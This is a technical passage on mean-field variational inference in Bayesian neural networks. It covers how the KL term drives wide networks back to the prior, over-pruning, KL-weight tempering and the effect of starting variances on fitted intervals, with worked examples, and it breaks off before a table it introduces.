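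A network with one input, 1,000 hidden units and no nonlinearity computes $f(x) = \sum_m b_m a_m x$, a straight line through the origin. Each incoming weight $a_m$ has a prior variance of 1 and each outgoing weight $b_m$ a prior variance of 1/1,000, so the slope has a prior variance of 1. The data in this example are ten measurements, all at inputs of 1 or −1, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The true slope is 2.6, but noise has pushed the least-squares estimate up to 3.

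The limiting Gaussian process, which should be close to the exact posterior at this width, gives a 95% function interval of 2.73 ± 0.59 at $x = 1$, which contains the true value. The best mean-field Gaussian gives 0 ± 1.94, which is more than three times as wide but does not contain the true value. Both intervals follow from formulas for linear networks with one hidden layer in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026).

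### Why the mean returns to zero

If all weights are independent, the mean slope is the sum of the products of the means of $a_m$ and $b_m$. A non-zero mean slope therefore requires at least one unit whose weights both have non-zero means, which increases the KL term. A slope of size $w$ adds at least $\sqrt{1000}\,w$ to the KL term, or 31.6 per unit of slope, while the expected log-likelihood improves by at most 30 per unit of slope. The increase in the KL term always exceeds the improvement in fit, so the best mean is exactly zero. For this dataset, Zhang and Randrianarisoa's result guarantees a mean of zero for any network with more than 900 hidden units.

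The exact posterior can avoid this KL penalty because its weights can be correlated. If $a_m$ and $b_m$ have a correlation of 0.086 in every unit, the mean slope is 2.73 even though every weight has a mean of zero. These correlations add only 3.7 to the KL divergence, whereas producing the same slope with a mean-field Gaussian adds 86. Ignoring correlations can therefore distort a network's mean prediction as well as its variance. In a linear model it distorts only the variance, because the mean prediction depends only on the means of the weights.

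The interval stays wide for a similar reason. Halving the variance of every outgoing weight would halve the variance of the prediction, but it would add about 97 to the KL term and improve the expected log-likelihood by only about 2.5.

### Over-pruning

In smaller networks, variational inference often switches off some hidden units. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, call this over-pruning.

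Suppose every weight and bias has a standard normal prior, and a hidden unit has 13 incoming weights and a bias. If fitting the data requires a standard deviation of 0.1 for each of these 14 parameters, together they add about 25 to the KL divergence, before counting any shift in their means. The alternative is to hold the unit's outgoing weight close to zero. The incoming weights and bias then have no effect on the prediction and can return to the prior, where they add nothing to the KL divergence.

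If the outgoing weight also returned to the prior, it would multiply the unit's random output by another random number and add noise to the prediction at every training input, lowering the expected log-likelihood. Holding the weight at zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 instead contributes about 4.1 to the KL term. Switching the unit off therefore reduces the KL term by at least 21, and the ELBO rises unless the unit was improving the expected log-likelihood by more than this reduction.

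Trippe and Turner fitted a mean-field network with 50 tanh units to the Boston Housing data, which has 506 records and 13 input variables. 39 of the units had outgoing weights confidently near zero and incoming weights at the prior, so only 11 contributed to the predictions. The ELBO improved throughout training, but the predictive log-likelihood improved at first and then got worse on both the training and test data. Overfitting would have kept improving the training log-likelihood, so its decline indicates underfitting.

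Poor optimisation might have been the cause, since the objective has many local optima and the gradients are noisy. To check this, Trippe and Turner drew the weights of a 50-unit network from the prior and used the network to generate datasets of 5, 25 and 100 noisy points. They then started training with the Gaussian's mean at the true weights and a small variance. Training still pruned many units, though fewer with more data. The sampled curves became a few steps, one for each remaining tanh unit.

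A bad starting mean cannot explain this result, because training moved away from the weights that had generated the data. The experiment shows that the objective can lead away from a good fit, but it doesn't establish that the pruned solution is the best one the ELBO allows.

If pruning is what harms the predictions, a Gaussian with fixed variances should do better, because it cannot make an outgoing weight nearly certain. Results on six small regression datasets were mixed. Fixed variances gave a clearly better test log-likelihood on the yacht data (−0.70 against −1.00) but a slightly worse one on the concrete data (−3.07 against −3.00), and the differences on the other four were small. Trippe and Turner also suggest that over-pruning explains why Blundell and colleagues could delete 98% of the weights in a digit classifier while its error rose only from 1.24% to 1.39%. They regard this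 compressibility as a shortcoming of the method, though it is often presented as an advantage.

### The theorem for wide networks

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that the return to the prior is general for a large class of networks. Their theorem assumes:

- a fully connected network of any fixed depth, with standard normal priors and each layer's output scaled so that the prior over functions converges as the width grows;
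- Gaussian noise with the same variance at every input;
- a fixed dataset;
- an activation function $\phi$ that is odd, meaning $\phi(-z) = -\phi(z)$, and Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded.

For networks with tanh or linear units, the predictive distribution of the best mean-field Gaussian converges to that of the prior as the width tends to infinity. The exact posterior instead converges to the posterior of the limiting Gaussian process, which does fit the data. A version of this result covers sigmoid units, which are odd functions apart from an added constant. A bias on the output can still shift the whole curve up or down to match the average measurement.

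The proof begins by comparing the best mean-field Gaussian with the prior. The prior is also a mean-field Gaussian, so the best one has an ELBO at least as high. Because the prior's KL term is zero, the best Gaussian's KL term can be no larger than its improvement in expected log-likelihood over the prior. That improvement is bounded because the log-likelihood cannot exceed its value for a perfect fit, and the bound does not grow with the network's width.

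The next step turns this limit on the KL term into a limit on the mean prediction. With an odd activation function, a unit whose incoming weights have mean zero also has a mean output of zero. A non-zero mean prediction therefore needs non-zero means in both layers, as in the linear example, and the KL term limits how large these can be. For one hidden layer of $M$ units and $D$ inputs, Coker and colleagues show that

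$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_q f(x)\bigr| \le \frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{1 + \lVert x\rVert^2/D}{M}}\;\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(w)\bigr).$$

Since the KL term stays bounded, the mean prediction shrinks to zero at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{M}$. The variance returns to its prior value by a similar bound. The improvement in expected log-likelihood then disappears, so the KL term must fall to zero, and the whole predictive distribution returns to the prior.

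The model underfits, and its intervals are wide because the prior's are. A user would see a flat line with a broad band around it, whatever the data. More data delay the effect because they raise the upper bound on the KL term.

The bound is too loose to predict when a practical network will fail. If the KL term is 100 and there is one input with $x = 1$, the bound guarantees a mean below 0.1 only for networks with more than about 890,000 hidden units. Actual networks fail at much smaller widths. With two training points at heights −1 and 1, Coker and colleagues found a mean within about 0.01 of zero at widths above 1,000. On several real and synthetic datasets, the error of tanh networks also rose with width. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports experiments with networks of up to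 32,000 units, in which the variance approached its prior value more slowly than the mean did.

The theorem does not hold for ReLU units, which are not odd functions. Under the prior, a ReLU unit's average output is positive and depends on the input. Shifting the mean of every outgoing weight by $1/\sqrt{M}$ therefore produces a curved mean prediction and adds only 0.5 to the KL divergence at any width. Coker and colleagues used this to construct a dataset that a very wide ReLU network does fit. But on the other datasets they tried, ReLU networks also fitted worse as they got wider, and it was often unclear whether their predictions were returning to the prior.

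The theorem is also relevant to the dispute over depth. Deep mean-field networks can represent good predictive distributions, but in a wide enough tanh network those distributions do not maximise the ELBO.

Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, attribute the excessive KL penalty to the many weight vectors that fit the data equally well, such as those that differ only in the order of the hidden units. Under certain conditions, a mixture covering all of these equivalents has the same expected log-likelihood as the single fitted Gaussian but a smaller KL divergence to the prior. The single Gaussian's ELBO is lower by the difference, which they call the invariance gap. The gap vanishes when the Gaussian equals the prior, so maximising the ELBO pushes the fit towards the prior.

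Kurle and colleagues could calculate the gap exactly for a linear model in which only the average of the weights affects the prediction, but they had no efficient way to calculate it for a neural network. In the linear model, with ten identical measurements of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.24, the KL term of the Gaussian that gives the exact predictions grows by about 2.1 with each additional weight. The best Gaussian's KL term cannot exceed 171 in this example, so beyond about 80 weights the Gaussian with the exact predictions cannot be the best one.

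### What a lower KL weight does

If the KL term is too strong, the obvious remedy is to multiply it by a weight $T$ below 1. With Gaussian noise, this has the same effect as setting the model's noise variance to $Ts^2$ instead of $s^2$. As $T$ decreases, the fit moves closer to the data, and the variance of the curve eventually shrinks.

In the example with 1,000 linear units, the mean and the variance respond at very different KL weights. The table gives the best mean-field interval at $x = 1$, where the true value is 2.6.

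| KL weight | Centre | 95% interval extends | Contains the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ±1.94 | No |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | ±1.97 | Yes |
| 0.086 | 2.73 | ±1.79 | Yes |
| 0.0013 | 3.00 | ±0.59 | Yes |
| 0.0001 | 3.00 | ±0.19 | No |
| Limiting Gaussian process | 2.73 | ±0.59 | Yes |

A KL weight of 0.086 gives the right centre, but the interval is three times too wide. At 0.0013 the width is right, but the prior has almost no influence on the mean, so the centre has moved to the least-squares slope. At 0.0001 the centre is the same, but the interval is so narrow that it misses the true value, whereas at a weight of 1 the interval is too wide.

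Zhang and Randrianarisoa proved that this mismatch gets worse as the number of hidden units, $M$, grows. The mean starts to respond when the KL weight is of order $1/\sqrt{M}$, but the variance starts to respond only when the weight is of order $1/M$. With a million hidden units, the mean in the example would stay at zero until the KL weight fell to about 0.03, and the variance would be correct at a weight of about 0.0000013. They also showed that no rule setting the KL weight to $T = \tau/M^c$, where $\tau$ and $c$ are positive constants, gives both the right mean and the right variance as $M$ goes to infinity.

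The theory was tested on 40 simulated points with two inputs, using networks of up to 268 million units. At the test input, the limiting Gaussian process had a mean of 1.026 and a variance of 0.25. With $T$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$ and a suitable constant, the variational mean approached 1.026, but the variance stayed near its prior value of 0.5. With $T$ proportional to $1/M$, the variance could be brought to 0.25, but the mean approached the least-squares value of 2.051, twice the Gaussian process mean.

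The analysis covers only linear networks with one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs of equal scale. It describes the best possible Gaussian, which gradient training may not reach. Odgers and colleagues studied cooling in linear regression, where it leaves the mean unchanged, but its effect on wide networks is still an open question.

Some evidence points to the same trade-off in nonlinear networks. Kurle, Klushyn and Herbrich (2024), in *BALI*, propose a different way to fit Bayesian networks and compare it with Bayes by Backprop at three KL weights. They used three hidden layers of 256 tanh units, or about 132,000 weights for a network with one input and one output. One dataset had 32 points from a sum of two sine waves and a straight line, in two clusters with a gap between them. The others were a single oscillating curve and a two-class problem. Bayes by Backprop underfitted when the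 KL weight was large and was overconfident when it was small. This fits the linear theory, but they compared the methods using plots of the predictions, without measuring coverage or running HMC for reference. Sensitivity indices measure the KL weight's influence more systematically.

### When bias and narrow intervals occur together

In the linear example, the interval can be biased or narrow, but not both, because the KL term that holds the mean at zero also keeps the variance near its prior value. When the KL term is weak enough for the interval to narrow, the mean has already moved to fit the data.

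Over-pruning can make an interval both too narrow and wrongly centred, depending on the prior on the outgoing weights. In the linear example, their prior variance is 1/1,000, so a unit that has learned nothing can stay at the prior while adding very little noise, but all 1,000 units together keep the interval wide. In the housing network, with a prior variance of 1, the 39 idle tanh units could have added a variance of up to 39. Training instead concentrates their outgoing weights so tightly around zero that the units contribute to neither the mean nor the variance. In Trippe and Turner's simulation with five data points, the exact posterior should be wide for most of the outgoing weights. The fitted Gaussian was concentrated near zero for these weights, and its curves were biased towards a few steps.

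The interval can also be both too narrow and wrongly centred in a gap between clusters of data, where a low KL weight shrinks the variance and there are no measurements to correct the fitted curve.

In the simulations by Yao and colleagues, bias was probably the main fault of Bayes by Backprop, while probabilistic backpropagation probably had both errors.

Bias at the training inputs is easier to detect than a narrow interval in a gap, because it leaves large training residuals. In the linear example at full KL weight, the average squared residual is about ten times the noise variance. This check works only if the noise level is known. If the model estimates the noise level, its estimate can include the misfit. The observation interval then widens, but the function interval is still centred in the wrong place.

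## How the starting mean and covariance affect the fitted intervals

The Gaussian that maximises the ELBO depends on the model and the data, not on the starting mean and covariance, but the fitted interval can depend on these starting values for any of three reasons. First, training may stop while the variances are still moving away from their starting values, which is the only case where longer training helps. Second, the ELBO may have several local optima, and the starting values then determine which one training reaches. Third, the objective may have no KL term, so nothing changes the variance in directions that the data do not inform.

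### Linear regression, where the start is eventually forgotten

With a Gaussian prior and a known noise level, the ELBO for linear regression has a single optimum. For a mean-field Gaussian, this is because the divergence from the Gaussian posterior is bowl-shaped in the means and has one minimum in each variance. *Understanding Stochastic Natural Gradient Variational Inference* (Wu and Gardner, 2024) gives a more general condition. If the prior and the approximation are Gaussian, a log-concave likelihood is enough, meaning one whose logarithm never curves upwards as the weights change. A neural network's likelihood generally fails this condition because the network is not linear in its weights.

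If there is a single optimum, the fit converges to the same answer from any start, but it may take many steps. *Nearly Dimension-Independent Convergence of Mean-Field Black-Box Variational Inference* (Kim, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) bounds the number of steps for posteriors whose log density is smooth and curves downwards at some minimum rate everywhere. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the distance from the start to the optimum, so starting ten times further away adds a fixed number of steps. The number of weights also has little effect, and none in linear regression, where the curvature is constant. But the bound grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature, and this ratio is large when the data determine some weights precisely and others hardly at all.

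The bound assumes an algorithm that updates each standard deviation directly. Bayes by Backprop instead updates $\rho$, where $\sigma = \log(1 + \exp(\rho))$. This changes the shape of the objective without moving the optimum or creating new ones. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Convergence of Black-Box Variational Inference* that with such a transformation the negative ELBO is no longer strongly convex, even if the posterior is well behaved, and that convergence can be slower as a result.

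### Stopping before the variances have settled

Practitioners usually start the standard deviations well below the prior's. In *probly* (2026), a benchmark of methods for measuring a model's uncertainty starts them at a fiftieth of the prior value. For the CIFAR-10 image dataset, they start at 0.01 with a prior standard deviation of 0.5. For ImageNet, they start at 0.001 with a prior of 0.05, and the benchmark sets the means to the weights of a trained network.

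Training can take thousands of steps to undo such a start. If the data do not constrain a weight with a standard normal prior, its best standard deviation is 1, which corresponds to $\rho = \log(e - 1) = 0.54$. If training starts at $\rho = -5$, where the standard deviation is 0.0067, $\rho$ has to rise by 5.54. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides a running average of the gradient by a running measure of its typical size, so a parameter with a steady gradient moves by about one learning rate per step, whatever the gradient's size. At a learning rate of 0.001, the rise in $\rho$ therefore takes about 5,500 full-size steps.

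Now suppose the model is $f_w(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and the data are 1,000 measurements at $(1, 0)$ with a noise standard deviation of 1. The data determine $w_1$ precisely, so its best standard deviation is 0.032. They give no information about $w_2$, so its posterior is the prior, and a correct 95% function interval at $(0, 1)$ is ±1.96. The table shows the fitted interval there during training if $w_2$ starts with mean 0 and every step has full size. The coverage figures assume that the true $w_2$ is a draw from the prior.

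| Adam steps | $\rho$ | Standard deviation of $w_2$ | 95% interval at (0, 1) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.0067 | ±0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.018 | ±0.04 | 3% |
| 2,000 | −3 | 0.049 | ±0.10 | 8% |
| 3,000 | −2 | 0.13 | ±0.25 | 20% |
| 4,000 | −1 | 0.31 | ±0.61 | 46% |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.69 | ±1.36 | 83% |
| 5,541 | 0.54 | 1.00 | ±1.96 | 95% |

The standard deviation of $w_1$ takes only about 1,600 full-size steps to converge. After 2,000 steps, the interval at the training input could therefore be correct while the interval at $(0, 1)$ is still a twentieth of its proper width. The mean-field Gaussian family does not cause this error, because the weights are also independent in the exact posterior.

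The loss curve barely shows that the approximate posterior for $w_2$ is still too narrow. At 2,000 steps, widening it would still raise the ELBO by 2.5 in total, but only by about 0.001 per step. A single-draw estimate of the ELBO fluctuates by about 0.7 in this example, so the gain of about 0.1 over 100 steps would be too small to see. In a network with thousands of unconstrained weights, the combined improvement is easier to see, especially if one plots the KL term separately to check whether it is still falling.

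The 5,500 steps are specific to these settings. A learning rate of 0.01 would cut them to about 550. Noisy gradients would raise the number, because Adam takes smaller steps on average when the gradient keeps changing sign. If the noise were ten times the average gradient, progress would be about ten times slower. Plain gradient descent is also sensitive to the scale of the loss. While the standard deviation is small, the slope of the ELBO in $\rho$ is about 1 for an unconstrained weight, so plain gradient descent initially moves as fast as Adam. But many programs divide the loss by the number of measurements. With 1,000 measurements, this makes each step 1,000 times smaller, so more than five million steps are needed. Lowering the KL weight slows plain gradient descent in the same way, because only the KL term widens the unconstrained weights.

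Unfinished training can also be mistaken for an effect of the data. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) studied graph neural networks, which take networks of connected items as input, with a Gaussian over the weights of the output layer. The average standard deviation of those weights rose from 0.05 with 1% of the data to 0.11 with 20%, although more data should narrow a posterior. The paper suggests that the learned features and the output weights adapt to each other. Unfinished training would produce the same pattern if every run made the same number of passes through its data, because the run with 20% would then take twenty times as many steps as the run with 1%. With the settings above, the standard deviation takes only about 800 steps to grow from 0.05 to 0.11.

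Farquhar, Osborne and Gal (2019), in *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe a common recipe for large networks in which practitioners train the means on the likelihood alone, switch to the ELBO with tiny starting variances, and deliberately stop before the variances grow enough to spoil the predictions. One method they cite starts the variances at $10^{-6}$, a standard deviation of 0.001. They argue that the result is close to an ordinary network with fixed weights and cannot be regarded as a posterior approximation obtained from the ELBO. The width of its function intervals depends partly on the starting variance and the number of training steps, which provide no evidence about the curve.

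### Why not start with large variances

Starting at the prior's standard deviation would mean that the standard deviations of unconstrained weights don't have far to move, but it makes the likelihood gradient very noisy. For example, take a linear model with 10,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and one measurement with a noise standard deviation of 1. If the mean prediction is too low by 1, the average likelihood gradient with respect to each weight's mean has size 1. If each weight has standard deviation $\sigma$, using a single draw of the weights adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100\sigma$ to the prediction, and therefore to the gradient.

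At $\sigma = 0.0067$ the noise in the gradient is 0.67, which is smaller than the signal. The noise rises to 30 at $\sigma = 0.3$ and 100 at $\sigma = 1$, where it would take an average of about 10,000 draws to reduce it to the size of the signal. The KL term has a closed form, so its gradient needs no sampling and pulls steadily towards the prior.

The noise averages to zero, so it does not change which Gaussian is best. But with finite steps it keeps the means fluctuating, which harms a precise fit to the data much more than it harms the KL term. The problem is smaller under a prior that gets narrower as the number of inputs grows. In the example, a prior standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$ would give a gradient noise of only 1 if training started at the prior.

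Farquhar and colleagues observed the same difficulty in real networks. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, almost every draw lies about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$ from the mean, where $D$ is the number of weights in the layer, and two draws are usually even further from each other. Different draws therefore give very different gradients. In an image-processing layer with 512 channels, Farquhar and colleagues found that the gradient variance at the start of training exploded once the standard deviation exceeded roughly 0.3. With a standard normal prior, the KL term pulls every standard deviation towards 1, so even a run that starts with small variances can drift well past this threshold.

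They followed one such run, which trained a network to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. After about 150 passes through the data, training accuracy began to fall and the likelihood gradient became much noisier. The total loss kept falling because the term that depends on the prior improved faster than the fit got worse. They concluded that the noise leads the optimiser to fit the prior at the expense of the data.

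Over-pruning and the return to the prior in wide networks could also explain a falling loss, since they can worsen the fit while the ELBO improves, even without gradient noise. *Good Initializations of Variational Bayes for Deep Models* (2018) reports that the KL term completely dominated the objective in a network with more than a million weights, and attributes this to the network having too many weights.

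A test in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) supports the noise explanation. It used the same Gaussian family but computed the likelihood gradient only from draws near the mean, which makes the gradient less noisy but biased. These runs outperformed standard mean-field runs with a starting standard deviation of 0.12. The advantage was greatest when each gradient used few draws, as expected if noise were the problem. But sampling near the mean also changes the objective, because the likelihood then penalises wide weight distributions less, so the test does not completely separate the effect of noise from that of the objective.

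Large starting variances can do further damage if the model also estimates the noise level $s$. For a given Gaussian over the weights, the ELBO is highest when $s^2$ equals the average squared residual plus the average variance of the curve at the training inputs. If the true noise variance is 0.01 but the curve's average variance at those inputs starts at 4, the best $s^2$ is at least 4, which reduces each measurement's weight relative to the KL term to at most 1/400 of what it should be. Training may then never reach a good fit. *An Analysis of Posterior Collapse, Parameterization and Initialization* (2026) describes this failure in deep Gaussian processes, a related model that stacks Gaussian processes in layers. In these models, starting with a small noise level strengthens the likelihood's penalty on variance and keeps the variances low.

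With small starting variances, the standard deviations of unconstrained weights again have far to grow. Going from 0.0005 ($\rho = -7.6$) to 1 would take more than 8,000 full-size Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Small starting variances avoid the noise, but they make it more likely that training will stop before these standard deviations have grown enough.

### Which peak the training finds

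When the exact posterior has several peaks, the starting mean and covariance can determine the fitted Gaussian, even if training converges. Gradient ascent improves the Gaussian locally, so a narrow starting Gaussian usually moves towards the peak whose slope contains its mean.

Many of these peaks are equivalent, because swapping two hidden units leaves the curve unchanged, as does reversing the signs of all of a tanh unit's weights. A network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units has $50! \times 2^{50}$, or more than $10^{79}$, equivalent versions of almost every weight vector. The predictions and the invariance gap that Kurle and colleagues describe are the same whichever version training finds.

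Other peaks represent different curves. For example, a network with two ReLU units can compute $f(x) = |x - k|$ as $\max(0, x - k) + \max(0, k - x)$. Suppose $k$ is the only unknown, its prior is wide and centred on zero, and the data consist of one measurement of 1 at $x = 0$ with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Then $k = 1$ and $k = -1$ fit equally well, and the posterior has two peaks of equal mass, each with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

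At $x = 2$, the predicted value is near 1 for the first peak and near 3 for the second. With a small starting variance, training from a mean of 0.5 gives a 95% function interval of 1 ± 0.2, and training from a mean of −0.5 gives 3 ± 0.2. Each interval contains only about 48% of the exact posterior. The two fits have the same ELBO, so it can't be used to choose between them. Because $k$ is a single weight, a full-covariance Gaussian would make no difference. The starting mean also determined which peak was fitted in Sheng and colleagues' two-weight example.

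The starting variance can select a peak as well. Suppose the posterior for one weight is a mixture with 20% of its mass in a narrow peak at 0, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 80% in a wide peak at 3, with a standard deviation of 1. Both runs start with a mean of 0:

- With a starting standard deviation of 0.01, the Gaussian widens to about 0.05 and stays on the narrow peak. Its 95% interval is 0 ± 0.1 and contains 19% of the posterior.
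- With a starting standard deviation of 1, most draws fall outside the narrow peak, where the density rises towards 3. The Gaussian moves to the wide peak and ends with an interval of 3 ± 1.96, which contains about 76% of the posterior.

The second fit's ELBO is about 1.4 higher, but the first run cannot reach that fit even with longer training, because every small change to its Gaussian lowers the ELBO.

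*Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) raises a similar concern about networks. If the standard deviations start near zero and the KL weight rises gradually from a low value, early training resembles that of an ordinary network, which makes optimisation easier. But by the time the KL term is strong enough to widen the weight distributions, the means may have settled where extra variance would badly harm the fit, so the distributions stay narrow and the uncertainty estimates are poor. The paper instead uses a small set of random factors that multiply the ordinary weights. These factors start centred near 1 or −1, with standard deviations of about 0.3 to 0.65. Because there are few of them, such a wide start is more practical than it would be for every weight in a large layer.

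If every weight in a mean-field network with linear or tanh units starts with a mean of exactly zero, changing the mean of a single weight leaves the average prediction at zero. The average gradient is therefore zero for every mean except that of the output bias, and only sampling noise can move the others. Random starting means avoid this problem, but which peak the fit reaches then depends on the random seed.

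The starting point does not always matter this much. In very wide networks, Coker and colleagues tried very small starting variances and means pretrained on the likelihood, and neither had much effect on the results after training on the ELBO. Foong and colleagues started one of their fits with in-between uncertainty, but it disappeared during 100,000 iterations on the ELBO alone.

### When the objective has no KL term

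The effect of the starting covariance is permanent if training maximises only the expected log-likelihood. In a linear model with more weights than measurements, some directions in weight space do not affect the predictions at any training input. The variance in those directions does not affect the objective, so training does not shrink it to zero, even though widening the Gaussian never increases the objective.

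Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, worked out where gradient descent ends in this case. They measure the distance between two distributions by the 2-Wasserstein distance. Its square is the average squared distance between a draw from one distribution and a draw from the other, when one pairs the draws so as to make this average as small as possible. For two Gaussians, it is

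$$W_2^2(q, q_0) = \lVert\mu - \mu_0\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Bigl(\Sigma + \Sigma_0 - 2\bigl(\Sigma^{1/2}\,\Sigma_0\,\Sigma^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}\Bigr).$$

For a single weight, the squared distance is $(\mu - \mu_0)^2 + (\sigma - \sigma_0)^2$. Shrinking a standard deviation from 1 to 0 adds only 1 to the squared distance, but it makes the KL divergence to the prior infinite.

Their Theorem 1 concerns a linear model with $P$ weights, fewer than $P$ measurements and Gaussian noise of known variance. The approximation is $\mathcal{N}(\mu, SS^{\top})$, where the matrix $S$ has no entries fixed at zero, and gradient descent adjusts $\mu$ and $S$. If the learning rates allow training to converge to a minimum of the expected loss, it converges to the minimum closest to the starting Gaussian in 2-Wasserstein distance. The theorem also holds for stochastic gradient descent and for gradient descent with momentum.

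To see why, write the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$. Up to a constant, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\Bigl(\lVert y - X\mu\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(XSS^{\top}X^{\top}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

This is zero only if the mean prediction passes through every measurement and has no variance there. The gradients are

$$\nabla_\mu = -\frac{1}{s^2}X^{\top}(y - X\mu), \qquad \nabla_S = \frac{1}{s^2}X^{\top}XS.$$

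The gradients with respect to $\mu$ and $S$ both begin with $X^{\top}$, so every update to $\mu$ and to each column of $S$ is a weighted sum of the training inputs. The mean and covariance therefore keep their starting values in directions orthogonal to all the training inputs. The zero-loss solution with the smallest 2-Wasserstein distance from the starting distribution also keeps these values.

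Two weights and one measurement are enough to show this. Let the measurement be $y = 2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, with $s = 1$. The data inform the sum $w_1 + w_2$ but not the difference $w_1 - w_2$. Start with both means at 0 and $S$ equal to the identity matrix, so each weight has a standard deviation of 1, and use a learning rate of 0.1. The first update gives

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - 0.1\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & -0.1 \\ -0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

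The prediction at an input $x$ has variance $\lVert S^{\top}x\rVert^2$. The update reduces this variance from 2 to 1.28 at $(1, 1)$, but it is still $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ at $(1, -1)$.

| Steps | Mean at (1, 1) | Variance at (1, 1) | Mean at (1, −1) | Variance at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.34 | 0.21 | 0 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.98 | 0.0003 | 0 | 2 |

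The 95% interval at $(1, -1)$ is 0 ± 2.77 at every step. If the standard deviations had started at 0.01, it would have been 0 ± 0.028 at every step. If the means had started at 1.5 and −1.5, the centre would have stayed at 3. Adding a KL term with a standard normal prior would instead move the mean at $(1, -1)$ to 0 and the variance to 2 from any start, given enough steps.

The result depends on allowing the weights to be correlated. At the end of training, the two weights each have a variance of 0.5 and a correlation of −1, so their sum is certain but their difference is not. A mean-field Gaussian has variance $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, which is zero only if both weights are certain. Without a KL term, gradient descent therefore shrinks its intervals to zero width at every input, including $(1, -1)$. Theorem 1 does not cover a diagonal covariance, and Wenger and colleagues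 leave other covariance parametrisations as an open problem.

Starting at the prior also does not always reproduce the exact posterior. It does in the example when the measurement is noise-free, because the two weights have equal prior variances. If their prior standard deviations were 1 and 2 instead, gradient descent from the prior would end with a mean of 0 and a variance of 5 at $(1, -1)$, whereas the exact posterior for a noise-free measurement would have a mean of −1.2 and a variance of 3.2.

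Suppose the true weights are drawn from the starting Gaussian and the measurements have no noise. Wenger and colleagues also proved that the fitted variance then equals the expected squared error of the mean prediction at every training step and every test input. In the example, after five steps the fitted standard deviation and the typical error at $(1, 1)$ are both 0.46. Stopping early therefore does not make these intervals overconfident, whereas it does when ELBO training starts from small variances. But the guarantee requires the starting covariance to match the spread of the true weights. If the starting standard deviations were a hundred times too small, the fitted standard deviation would be a hundred times smaller than the typical error at every step.

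The guarantee also fails when the measurements are noisy. The final curve passes exactly through each measurement, and its function interval has zero width there. If a measurement is off by 0.5, the curve is off by the same amount at that point, and the interval misses the true value. Removing the KL term can therefore preserve uncertainty away from the data while making the intervals completely overconfident at the training inputs.

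Near any given weight vector, the data do not inform the directions at right angles to the gradients of a neural network's outputs at the training inputs. These gradients change as the weights change, so the uninformed directions change too. A direction that has no effect on the fit at the start of training may affect it later, and its variance will then shrink. Wenger and colleagues expect initialisation to have a more complicated effect in deep networks, which their theorems do not cover.

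## Experiments that change the starting point

There is little theory on how initialisation affects a deep network trained on the ELBO, so most of the evidence comes from experiments that vary the initialisation and keep the network and data the same. These experiments mostly report prediction error, log-likelihood or calibration error, which are more informative about training than about predictive intervals. None of the network experiments below measured coverage. The simulations that did measure it did not isolate the effect of initialisation, because Yao and colleagues kept only the best of their 20 random starts, and Sheinkman and Wade changed the initialisation rule along with the depth.

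### A start built from linear regressions

In 2018, *Good Initializations of Variational Bayes for Deep Models* proposed setting the starting Gaussian one layer at a time:

1. Take a small random batch of training data and pass its inputs through the layers already set, using weights drawn from their Gaussians.
2. For one unit of the next layer, fit a Bayesian linear regression from the layer's inputs to the measurements.
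3. Set the unit's starting means to the posterior means of the regression. Set each starting variance to $1/\Lambda_{ii}$, where $\Lambda$ is the precision matrix of the regression's posterior.
4. Repeat with a new batch for every other unit, then apply the activation function and move on to the next layer.

Each unit's regression uses a different batch of data, because all the units in a layer are fitted to the same measurements and would start out identical if each regression used the full dataset. The idea behind the method is that if the first layer already captures much of the relationship, later layers only have to make small changes. In a test on an image classifier, batches of 64 to 128 examples gave almost as good a starting likelihood as larger ones.

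The paper's opening example is a simple regression using a network with three hidden layers of 500 tanh units. The root mean squared error was still 0.613 after more than 600 passes through the data from a poor start, compared with 0.315 after a few passes from the layer-by-layer start. The slow run had not converged, so the example shows a large difference in speed but does not show that the two starts lead to different final fits.

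The likelihoods printed for this example are not consistent with the errors. The average negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better, is 29.4 for the poor start and −5.8 for the layer-by-layer start. If the predictive variance is the same at every input, an error of 0.315 allows an average no lower than

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\bigl(2\pi e \times 0.315^2\bigr) = 0.26.$$

A predictive standard deviation of 0.08 would give about 28 for the poor start and +6 for the other start, so the minus sign may be a misprint. The comparison of errors does not depend on the sign.

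The paper's larger comparison used six starting points. The table shows results averaged over five random splits of Protein, a dataset with 45,730 points and nine input variables. The networks had 100 ReLU units per layer. In the table, "inputs" and "outputs" are the numbers of inputs and outputs of a layer.

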